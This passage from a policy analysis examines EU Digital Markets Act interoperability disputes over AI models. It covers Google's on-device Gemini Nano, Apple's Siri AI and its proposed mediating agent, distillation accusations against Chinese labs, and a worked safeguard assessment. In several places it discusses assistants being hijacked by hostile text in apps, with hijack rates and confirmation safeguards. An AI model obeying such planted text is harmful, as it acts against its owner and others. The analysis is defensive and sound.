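| Filters | On the developer's servers | On the developer's servers | On the device |
| Customer checks | Before access, and again if the use changes | The same, plus a check of the customer's examples | On the app's maker, but not on the phone's owner |
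| Monitoring | The developer can examine requests and answers | The same | Little or none of the content |
| Usage rules | The developer can detect a breach and close the account | The same, and it can delete the adjusted copy | The developer depends on others to report a breach |

Ordinary access leaves the developer in control of every layer of safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards a model acquired in training, even if the customer doesn't intend this. But if the adjusted copy stays on the developer's servers, the developer can test it before the customer uses it and keep the same filters around it. A developer that already sells fine-tuning to other businesses would have to explain why a competitor's training examples were more dangerous than those of its existing customers.

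A model that runs on a phone keeps some layers of protection and loses others. Google's compact model, Gemini Nano, runs inside an Android system service called AICore. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, describe safety training and filters on input and output. When Google trains a small add-on to adapt the model to an app, it includes safety examples suited to that app.

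The filters therefore still work on the phone, but monitoring largely disappears. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a guide for developers, explains that AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of the model's inputs or outputs. This protects the phone's owner, because Google can't read a private message that the model has summarised. It also prevents Google from noticing if someone uses the model to write 5,000 fake bank messages. Google (2026) lists monitoring after launch among its general protections against AI risks, but on the phone it has given up much of that protection for privacy.

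Google limits how much an app can use the model. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, AICore rejects requests from an app that makes too many in a short time, and can also enforce a longer-term quota, such as a daily one. The app must also be the one the owner is using. These limits seem intended mainly to save battery and processing power, although they also slow mass misuse. The Android decision requires equal access, so if Google's own services can use the model in the background, Google may have to let rival assistants do the same.

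### Apple's complaint about models on the phone

Apple complained in May that the draft Android measures would make Google open its on-device models to all outside developers "regardless of their intentions, capabilities, plans or known track record". Apple could find nothing in the draft that would let Google exclude a developer, even after discovering that the developer was breaking the law. Apple mentioned nudification apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes. EU institutions had just said they intended to ban these apps.

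This is the closest the DMA disputes have come to a mandate for a model API. Google must share a model with its competitors, and a person in those photographs may have no connection with Google, the developer or the phone's owner.

The final measures address part of the complaint. The European Commission describes the models as "already made accessible to third parties", so the decision guarantees rivals equal access to something Google had already chosen to share. Apple made a similar choice when it announced that app developers would get direct access to the on-device language model at the core of its own AI features (Apple, 2025).

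Google and Apple both use contracts to control how developers use their models. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) forbid developers to bypass the model's safety features, use it to give medical advice or put it in apps aimed at children. A clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires developers who use Apple's model to follow its acceptable-use rules and "maintain reasonable guardrails". The clause also covers adapters, add-ons that adjust the model for a particular task. Apple therefore lets outsiders customise its model and relies partly on them to keep it safe.

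But a contract is of limited use unless the company can end it, and on this point Apple's complaint still has some force. The power of suspension that Wolters Kluwer describes applies to certified assistants and the five features for which Google can require certification, which do not include on-device models. The Commission's explanation of the decision neither allows Google to exclude an abusive developer from the models nor forbids it. The integrity clause may not help, because a fake photograph of a stranger leaves the phone's software intact. Google would have a better argument if the abuse broke another law that Article 8(1) requires it to respect when it complies with the DMA.

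The Commission could settle this by confirming that Google may exclude a developer that uses the models to break the law or deliberately evades their filters. Google should have to produce evidence and treat its own partners the same way.

That power would probably achieve less than Apple implies. Google itself would rarely discover the abuse, because AICore keeps no record of it. An excluded developer could also install a different model, possibly one without filters, since the decision requires Google to let outsiders run their own models on the phone and share them with other apps. The nudification app in Apple's example would need a model other than Gemini Nano anyway, because the functions in Google's guide include describing images, rewriting messages and transcribing speech, but not editing photographs.

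Google's executives seem less concerned about the models than Apple is. Kleidermacher and Liderman do not mention on-device models in the body of their August post.

Apple also warned that letting third-party models use privileged parts of the system would give malicious code a new way into the phone. The draft required Google to open the privileged interfaces that AICore uses, or provide equivalents. The final text, as Wolters Kluwer quotes it, excludes functions "available only to internal operating system components". This exclusion addresses at least part of Apple's concern, but how much depends on which functions Google puts in that category.

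### Two complaints that are not about security

Apple also objected on legal grounds that the Commission was treating on-device models as part of Android when rivals wanted to use Google's, and as separate services when rivals wanted to install their own. Apple argued that Article 6(7) does not allow the same component to be both. The final decision nevertheless covers both kinds of access. The Commission could reply that each kind helps different competitors, since one company may want to build an assistant on Google's model while another wants to replace that model with its own. A court may have to decide whether Article 6(7) permits this, but the answer won't depend on how dangerous the models are.

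The other complaint is about money. Apple said that on-device models cost billions of dollars to develop. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, warned of "a serious risk of free-riding" that would reduce the incentive to innovate. Like Meta's complaint about its investment in the WhatsApp interface, these objections may be a reason to discuss payment, but they don't involve a danger to users.

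Payment would matter more for a model in the cloud. When a rival's app uses Gemini Nano, the user's phone does the computing, but every answer from a model API uses the provider's hardware and electricity. Article 6(7) requires free access, and applying the same rule to cloud models would make providers pay more as their competitors grew. A mandate for model APIs would therefore need to let providers charge a reasonable price.

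### How the platform objections apply to an API

The table sorts the objections from the platform disputes by how well they apply to ordinary requests, and adds three that are largely new.

| Objection | Does it hold for ordinary requests? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the protected device | No | The customer sends data to the developer |
| Users cannot judge what they consent to | No | The developer is the one receiving their data |
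| Encryption stops protecting | No | The model needs readable text, whoever the customer is |
| More access gives attackers more ways in | Mostly not | A new customer uses an interface that is already open to others |
| Outsiders put too much load on the system | Partly | Computing power is scarce, but prices and limits can control demand |
| The developer gets blamed for others' faults | Partly | Its records can often show which customer was responsible |
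| Outsiders cannot be trusted | Yes, with specific evidence | A customer may fail to control its own users |
| Misuse harms people outside the contract | New | The model supplies abilities that someone can use against anyone |
| A duty to serve everyone removes a safeguard | New | Checking customers is one of the safety layers |
| Customers can copy the model | New | They can train another model on its answers |

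The objections about data fail because the travel company sends travellers' questions to the model's developer. The company may want to know how long the developer keeps them, but the developer can't use its own access to the questions as a reason to refuse the company access to the model.

The objection that access creates new ways to attack a system is stronger when the access is deeper. Attackers can study a model on a phone they own for as long as they like. Google's terms forbid developers to extract the parameters of its on-device model, but the terms may not deter someone who intends to steal them. Ordinary API access doesn't hand over the parameters, so a model's developer shouldn't cite the risk of losing them as a reason to refuse it.

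Distrust can justify refusal if the developer can point to a particular practice. Suppose the travel company lets anonymous users send any request, ignores reports of abuse, and resells its access to other businesses. The developer would have good reason to demand changes, and could demand the same of a rival that behaved this way.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Apple raised a version of this objection in its comments on Android. It argued that a phone owner's consent can't justify risks to other people, such as contacts whom a scammer could deceive by impersonating the owner. It compared relying on that consent to "letting the driver of a car decide whether the car should have brakes".

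Access to a model can give an attacker a skill they could use against anyone, such as writing convincingly in a language they don't speak or finding a weakness in a company's software. Access to a phone, by contrast, gives an attacker information about particular people.

The danger to strangers is a serious objection to mandated access, but it doesn't justify excluding competitors in particular. A rival AI company has no more obvious reason to help people commit fraud than a travel company does. The risk depends more on whether the customer knows who its users are, what it lets them do and how quickly it stops abuse. A developer that supplies a travel company with poor safeguards can't cite that danger as a reason to refuse a rival with good ones.

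The developer should also show what harm its own model would add. If a fraudster can already get a convincing fake bank message from several other services, refusing access to one more protects almost nobody, but if only two models can find a certain kind of software flaw, refusing access to either could matter a great deal. The developer has to name the dangerous ability, and preferably compare its model with others already available, because a general claim that the model is powerful would apply to every customer.

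### Checking customers before they get dangerous abilities

Developers sometimes limit a new capability to customers they have vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on general sale. They could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

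OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Security professionals who verify their identity can use OpenAI's models for defensive work that its safeguards might otherwise block.

The customer check matters here because defenders and criminals may make the same request. Either could ask the model to find a flaw in a web server and show that an attacker could exploit it. A filter that examines only the request can't distinguish between them. If the law required the developer to serve everyone equally, the developer would have to either give criminals this ability or withhold it from everyone, including the people who repair the software.

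Apple complained that the Android draft presumed access and made the platform justify each refusal. That presumption seems right for ordinary model access, because developers already sell it to a wide range of businesses. For abilities that developers give only to checked customers, it makes more sense for customers to show first that they qualify.

A developer can check its customers without excluding competitors. Google, whose models compete with Anthropic's, was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, along with Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. A small European security company might be just as trustworthy but have no such relationship with Anthropic. A mandate could require the developer to publish its conditions for access and consider anyone who applies. Reasonable conditions might cover the customer's purpose, its security and how it controls its employees' accounts.

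Early access also needs an end date or a clear condition for ending it. Giving defenders a head start makes sense while they repair flaws. If the developer later sells the model to ordinary businesses, it needs another reason to keep refusing a rival access.

### Copying a model through its answers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers on a very large scale to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

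| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, using tools, coding, operating a computer and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools |

The exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. That volume would not look unusual for a business customer, so limiting each account's usage might have achieved little. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, including shared payment methods, coordinated timing and large numbers of nearly identical prompts.

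Google and OpenAI made similar accusations the same month. Google described a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it reasoned, and OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies with "high confidence", partly from technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the identification. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Its complaint is that competitors used Claude without permission, through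 false accounts.

The security argument against distillation depends on how dangerous the copy is. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A copy certainly lacks the original's filters, customer checks and monitoring, which remain with Anthropic. But it might still learn to refuse some requests, and its developer could add new safeguards. Anthropic's post includes no tests of the distilled models. Comparing their responses to dangerous requests with Claude's would provide much better evidence.

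Anthropic also argues that distillation helps Chinese companies get around American export controls, which limit their access to advanced chips. That may concern the US government, but it gives a developer little reason to refuse API access to a competitor in Spain.

### Whether a duty to supply would make copying easier

All this copying happened while Anthropic had no duty to supply access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the three companies got access through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts, and that one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Refusing to sell probably made copying more expensive but didn't prevent it.

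A competitor with a legal right to access could use the API under its own name. The developer could then see all of the competitor's requests together and more easily notice if they seemed intended to collect training data. But the right would also protect a competitor that was copying the model if the developer had to keep serving it after finding evidence of the copying.

A mandate could forbid customers to train competing models on answers from the developer's model, and let the developer suspend any customer that appears to be doing so. The suspension would have to be quick. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A customer could collect millions of answers while a regulator spent a month considering whether to allow a suspension. The regulator could instead review the evidence soon after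 the suspension, and require the developer to restore access if the evidence was weak.

Usage restrictions should prohibit copying a model rather than competition in general. Google's terms for its on-device model forbid developers to use it to build "models or products that compete with the Services". A ban on training competing models could protect Gemini Nano from distillation. A ban on competing products would also stop companies from building rival products on the model without copying it, which could defeat the purpose of a mandate meant to help competitors.

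### How much a refusal can prevent

Developers already sell model access to many businesses, directly and through cloud platforms. Adding one competitor to these customers usually changes the chance of misuse very little, because the developer's filters and monitoring apply to the competitor too. The developer would have a stronger security objection if the competitor wanted access without those protections.

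Refusal also achieves less when people can get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are some months behind the best closed models. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had models among the top 15 on a leading performance ranking, and all three companies have released models for download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computers can choose whether to add filters, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it.

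Whether a delay of a few months is useful depends on the ability being withheld. It does almost nothing to stop fake bank messages, because older models can already write them. But it could make a large difference to a software company that has to repair a serious flaw before criminals find it. This supports a temporary restriction on a model with new hacking abilities, but not a general refusal to supply competitors. The developer should have to review the restriction once a downloadable model can do the same work about as well.

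### Competitors that have lost access

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, a coding software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships.

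OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf in July. Anthropic's models soon returned to Windsurf's product. Windsurf's customers were presumably no less likely to misuse Claude in July than in June, so OpenAI's planned purchase explains the cut-off much better than safety concerns do. Limited computing power was a more legitimate reason, but Anthropic could have dealt with it by reducing all customers' limits or charging more.

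Anthropic then cut off OpenAI itself, as Wired reported in August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing services or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and helped improve safety. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use the API for performance comparisons and safety tests.

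This exception makes a security justification harder to defend, because OpenAI could still send Claude requests, including the dangerous ones that a safety test needs. Anthropic objected to what OpenAI might build with the answers. If Anthropic had shown that OpenAI was training a model on them, it would have had a specific complaint about copying. Using Claude to write software is different from training a model on its answers, even when the software belongs to a competitor.

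Anthropic cites national security as the reason for its restriction on Chinese companies. The restriction depends on a company's location and ownership, which an outsider can usually check. But it applies to a Chinese-owned travel company as well as to a military supplier, so it is little indication of what a particular customer would do with the model. A European regulator could treat a restriction like this separately from competition between AI companies. If a developer then refused a European rival, the regulator could ask whether it would supply the same company under another owner, as Anthropic did with Windsurf.

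## Choosing a safeguard, with a worked assessment

A company that can't justify refusing a competitor may still be entitled to set a condition. But a bad condition can keep the competitor out almost as effectively as a refusal and leave users no safer.

### Six alternatives to refusal

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | What it costs a rival | How someone can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent screen | Access that the owner never wanted | A few seconds, and some lost customers | The gatekeeper frightens people, or the rival misleads them |
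| Certification by the gatekeeper | Careless or dishonest providers | Time, and showing a competitor how its product works | The gatekeeper is slow or strict with its strongest rivals |
| Certification by independent bodies | Careless or dishonest providers | Time and fees | Applicants choose the most lenient certifier |
| One technical standard for everyone | Weak products, including the gatekeeper's | Engineering work | An influential company gets the standard written around its own product |
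| Mediated access | Leaked data and unwanted actions | Dependence on the gatekeeper's software | The gatekeeper makes that software slow or limited, or learns from rivals' requests |
| Suspension after evidence of harm | Harm that would otherwise continue | Nothing at first, then possibly most of its customers | The gatekeeper suspends a rival on thin evidence |

Apple pointed out in its May comments on the Android draft that a consent screen that properly explained continuous access to the microphone, the display and other apps would be too long to read. It expected the Commission to reject such a screen as an obstacle to rivals. Apps can also force consent; a game might refuse to start until the user lets it listen all day. A regulator could forbid apps from demanding access they don't need, but somebody would then have to check what each app needs.

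Certification requires that check before access is granted. The main argument for letting the gatekeeper do the checking is that it knows its own system best. Some checks cover only the developer's identity. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* mentions Google's plan to require every app on certified Android devices to come from a verified developer, starting in September 2026 in certain countries outside the EU. This makes it harder for a scammer to return under a new name, but it doesn't test whether an assistant resists hijacking. It also gives Google some power over developers who avoid its store. The Commission says it is considering Google's reasons for the plan.

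Apple strongly opposes independent certifiers. It wrote that handing vetting to a third party "removes the referee from the pitch", because the platform company maintains the whole system and is blamed when something fails. But Apple also competes with some of the companies whose products it vets. In its comments on the DMA, Apple (2025) itself wanted the EU's independent data protection and cybersecurity agencies to have a say in enforcement. If those agencies are competent to check the Commission's work, they could also approve certifiers or hear appeals. They could discourage lenient certification by publishing how often each certifier's approved products later failed.

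A common standard removes some of the suspicion, since the gatekeeper has to pass it too. Apple calls this a "false equivalence" and says an unknown developer doesn't deserve the trust that a platform gives its own continuously audited components. If those components are that well audited, they should pass the test easily. Apple's stronger objection is that a single set of rules for all platforms would discourage different approaches to security. A standard can avoid this by setting a limit on how many attacks may succeed and leaving the design to each company. It will also need frequent updates, because attackers keep changing their methods.

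Suspension is the safeguard that burdens honest rivals least, but it helps only after someone has been harmed. That may be acceptable for an unwanted grocery order, which the shop can refund, but much less so for a leaked medical record. Suspension therefore works best as a backup to another safeguard.

### How mediated access would work

Suppose Marta has an iPhone and asks a rival assistant to tell Jonas when her train gets in. With direct access, the assistant would search her emails, find the ticket and operate her messaging app. With mediated access, it would ask an agent built into the operating system for the arrival time. The agent would search the emails and return only the time. The assistant would then ask the agent to send the message, and the agent could show it to Marta for approval first.

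Apple says such an agent could limit the data that reaches the assistant, keep sensitive parts of the phone out of view and check each proposed action. Rival assistants would get equivalent ways to launch and appear on screen. Apple also thinks the agent would save developers work by turning requests in ordinary language into reliable steps on the phone.

The design deals well with the objection about untrusted providers, because the rival doesn't receive Marta's other emails and so can't sell them or have them stolen. Hijacking is harder to prevent. Apple calls its agent "AI-native", and an AI agent that searches Marta's emails will also read any malicious ones. Mediated access would move much of the weakness into one program that Apple controls and every assistant uses. That could be an improvement if the agent is very robust, but a single successful attack might work through every assistant.

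Rivals would also depend heavily on Apple's software. If Apple's agent finds the wrong train, Marta will probably blame the rival's assistant. Some questions don't have a short answer that an agent can pass on. An assistant that suggests a birthday present for Jonas may need to read months of their messages, and one that receives only a summary will give worse advice. Apple would see what people ask its competitors to do, so a mandate should forbid Apple from using those requests to improve Siri.

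Whether mediated access counts as effective interoperability depends mostly on how Siri gets its data. If Siri sends its requests through the same agent, Apple has a strong incentive to make the agent fast and capable. If Siri reads the data directly, a regulator could give Siri and several rivals the same few hundred everyday tasks and compare how often each assistant succeeds and how long it takes.

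### The Siri AI dispute

Apple first proposed this design to the Commission in November 2025, according to a Financial Times report quoted on the blog Daring Fireball (Gruber, 2026). In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that Apple would also let more outside services work through Siri, as ChatGPT already did. That is different from letting a rival replace Siri.

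Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June and announced the same day that it would not be available on iPhones or iPads in the EU. It would also be unavailable on Apple Watches, because the watch needs an iPhone with Siri AI, but Macs and the Vision Pro would have it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) named the mediating agent Trusted System Agent and said it would let other assistants safely use the same features and capabilities as Siri AI. Apple had offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while it phased in the agent over 18 months, but said the Commission had accepted none of its proposals.

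Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave a different account the next day. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards, and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Chan reported that Regnier drew a comparison with a police officer, who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit.

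The two sides also disagree about how much Apple had shown the Commission. Gruber, who is firmly on Apple's side, says the company sent a team, including engineers, to Brussels last winter to ask whether the agent would comply with the DMA if Apple built it. In his account, the Commission wanted to see the finished system and hear from competitors before answering, and Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on something the Commission might reject. A Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had offered only a general concept. Gruber trusts Apple more on this point because the official was anonymous, but the Commission has since said publicly that Apple developed no concrete proposal that would comply.

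The agent did not exist when the Financial Times wrote about it on 1 July, and Apple wanted assurances before starting work. Pixel Envy cites an interview in the French publication Numerama in which Apple said that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June.

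The talks did not lead to a launch. iOS 27 came out without Siri AI for EU iPhones on 14 September, the date given in Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). In October, Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) described the negotiations as stalled. On 27 October Apple added French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean to Siri AI, but Nicolas's *Siri AI* (2026) reported that it was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU. The Commission says it will keep talking to Apple about a safe solution that complies with the law.

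### What the dispute says about mediated access

"Gradual rollout" and "exemption" both describe the same 18-month period, in which Siri AI would have had its full abilities from the first day while rivals waited for some or all of theirs. If the period had started with iOS 27, it would have ended in March 2028, more than seven months after Google's main deadline for Android. The Commission reasonably feared that people would settle on Siri AI in the meantime. So its refusal of the timetable doesn't mean it would reject a working agent, and it hasn't publicly ruled out mediated access.

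Apple also reasonably wants an answer before it starts building. A specification decision could provide one by setting out what result an agent must achieve. Apple would need to supply a detailed design, and the Commission would need to say which parts fall short. Apple could also release Siri AI's features in stages, each one when rivals can use it through the agent. EU customers would still wait for the most sensitive features, but Siri would not get a head start over rivals.

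The launch on Macs is weaker evidence against Apple than it looks. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the DMA designation doesn't cover the Mac's operating system, so Apple can offer Siri AI there without giving rivals equal access. Pixel Envy still finds Apple's concerns a little hollow, because third-party AI assistants already run on Macs. Apple could answer by showing how often those assistants have leaked data or taken unwanted actions.

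Siri AI is itself a considerable risk. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that the assistant needs deep access to people's mail, photographs, messages and calendars. Apple answers that it doesn't keep the data after processing a request and that outside researchers can inspect the system. Apple could ask every rival that wants direct access to meet the same two conditions, and would not have to build an agent first.

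### Two assistants ask for screen automation

The following example uses invented companies and figures. Alder and Birch each make an AI assistant, and both ask a gatekeeper for access to screen automation, which the gatekeeper's own assistant already has. The gatekeeper objects that the feature is dangerous.

The request is mainly for device access, but it also involves some service access because the assistant would work inside shops' and banks' apps. The gatekeeper can't use the shops' and banks' objections as grounds for protecting its phone. The duty to share the feature applies because the gatekeeper's own assistant has it.

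The gatekeeper has to name a harm and a victim, because "dangerous" is too vague to assess. Suppose it says that hostile text in an app could make the assistant buy something, send a message or change an account. The phone's owner is the main victim, but friends might receive scam messages and a shop might have to refund an order. The owner can't consent to the risk on their friends' behalf, so sending messages deserves particular care.

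The next step is to compare the applicants with the gatekeeper. Each assistant has 10,000 users and receives 50 hostile texts per user each year, for a total of 500,000 attacks. Multiplying this total by the hijack rate, which would come from tests like Gray Swan's contest, gives the expected number of incidents per year.

| Assistant | Hijack rate | Incidents | Users affected at least once | Incidents if confirmation stops 90% |
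|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper's | 0.5% | 2,500 | About 2,200 | 250 |
| Alder's | 0.6% | 3,000 | About 2,600 | 300 |
| Birch's | 2% | 10,000 | About 6,400 | 1,000 |

The number of affected users is calculated as if attacks were independent. If all their users had switched from the gatekeeper's assistant, Alder would add 500 incidents and Birch 7,500. If half of Birch's users had never had an assistant before, Birch would add 8,750, because only the other half would have had incidents with the gatekeeper's assistant, 1,250 in total.

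Alder's difference is small, and the gatekeeper would struggle to prove it. Showing with reasonable confidence that 0.6% is worse than 0.5% would take roughly 86,000 attacks on each assistant, while detecting Birch's difference would take fewer than 1,000. Alder should therefore get the feature on the same terms as the gatekeeper's own assistant, but Birch needs a further safeguard.

A consent screen would leave Birch's hijack rate at 2%. A better option is for the phone to ask the owner to confirm payments, messages and changes to accounts, showing the real amount or recipient. If this stops 90% of the incidents, 1,000 remain. Refusing Birch could easily protect people less, because if all its users went back to the gatekeeper's assistant, which doesn't ask for confirmation in this example, they would suffer 2,500 incidents. Refusal would lead to fewer incidents than confirmation only if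 under 40% of those users went back and the rest used no assistant.

Confirmation has to stop only 75% of the incidents to bring Birch's total down to the gatekeeper's, so the phone may be able to ask for confirmation less often. But the assessor should test the 90% figure on people who have used the assistant for several weeks, since many may have stopped reading the requests. If confirmation stopped only half the incidents, 5,000 would remain.

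The type of incident also matters. Confirmation may stop nearly every unwanted purchase but miss an attack that reads private messages. If most of the remaining 1,000 incidents were attacks on private messages, the gatekeeper could block Birch's assistant from messaging apps until its hijack rate fell, while still letting it order groceries.

An outside laboratory should be able to check the condition. For example, no more than 40 of 5,000 new attacks may succeed against an assistant with all its protections on. On average, about 25 would succeed against the gatekeeper's assistant, 30 against Alder's, 100 against Birch's without confirmation, and 10 against Birch's with it. Alder would pass about 97% of the time, and Birch would almost never pass without confirmation. The limit is set above 25 to leave some room for chance, because the gatekeeper's own assistant would fail a limit of 25 nearly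 half the time.

The laboratory should repeat the test when Birch changes its model. After six months, the assessor should compare the three assistants' real incidents per 10,000 users. If Birch now performs as well as the others, the gatekeeper should drop the extra confirmation or require it of everyone. If the gatekeeper won't provide its own figures, it should lose the right to impose the condition.

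### The same steps for a model with hacking skills

Now Birch asks an AI developer for API access to a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No DMA article gives Birch a right to that access, so the example assumes a new law that does.

| Step | Screen automation | Model with strong hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of access | Device access, with some service access | Model access |
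| Harm and victim | Unwanted actions, mainly against the phone's owner | Break-ins against people who have no connection with Birch |
| The company's own risk | Hijacking of its own assistant | Misuse by its own staff and existing customers |
| Narrowest safeguard | Confirmation of risky actions | Ordinary use at once, hacking skills only after a check |
| Condition others can verify | At most 40 successes in 5,000 attacks | Named users, proof of permission to test each system, and records open to an auditor |
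| Review | After a new model, and after six months | Also when a downloadable model can do the same work |

The biggest difference between an attack on a phone and misuse of a model is which safeguards work. Asking for confirmation works on a phone because the owner doesn't want the attack to succeed. It won't stop someone who is using a model to break into a hospital's computers, because that person will confirm every step.

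Counting incidents is less useful too. A hijacked shopping assistant usually harms one household, so 10,000 incidents are roughly ten times as bad as 1,000. But a single customer who finds a flaw in widely used software could attack thousands of organisations with it. Even if only one customer in 1,000 would do this, the average harm per customer is a poor guide to how bad the result could be.

Suspension also comes too late, because closing the account doesn't recover stolen data, and the attacker still knows about the flaw. These differences justify requiring Birch to qualify first, as developers' programmes for vetted security professionals already require. The developer should decide within a fixed time, because the differences don't justify an indefinite wait. If Birch wants to offer the skills to its own customers, it should have to vet those customers to the same standard.

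The developer would still need a separate reason to refuse Birch the model's ordinary abilities. If the developer can reliably block hacking requests, Birch can build a travel planner on the model during the check. If it can't, Birch may have to wait for access to the whole model, but then the developer should also withhold the model from its other unchecked customers.

### Signs of a pretext

Security can be an excuse for keeping a competitor out. A regulator should look more closely when it sees any of the following:

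- The company's own service doesn't meet the condition, or nobody has tested whether it does.
- The restriction depends on what the applicant sells. Meta's ban on AI companies let busy customer-service bots stay on WhatsApp.
- The danger seems to vanish when the applicant pays a fee or changes owner.
- Chosen partners get the same access without meeting the condition.
- The company accepts a similar risk on another product and can't explain the difference.
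- It describes a safer design for rivals but doesn't build it, or won't give details to the people who have to judge it.
- It won't show its evidence to an independent expert, even in confidence.
- The restriction has no end date, and no rival has ever satisfied it.

Some of these have innocent explanations. Apple may have held back from building its agent because it really did fear wasting two years' work. Its decision to withhold Siri AI is also hard to interpret. Giving up an important new feature in 27 countries is expensive, which suggests that Apple's concerns are serious. But withholding it also put pressure on the Commission, whose officials received hundreds of emails from angry consumers, according to the Financial Times report that Gruber quotes.

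A regulator doesn't need to determine a company's motive, since even a company with honest fears may have no evidence for them. The signs mainly help the regulator decide how much to take on trust. If several are present, it should have an outside laboratory repeat the company's tests before accepting a restriction.
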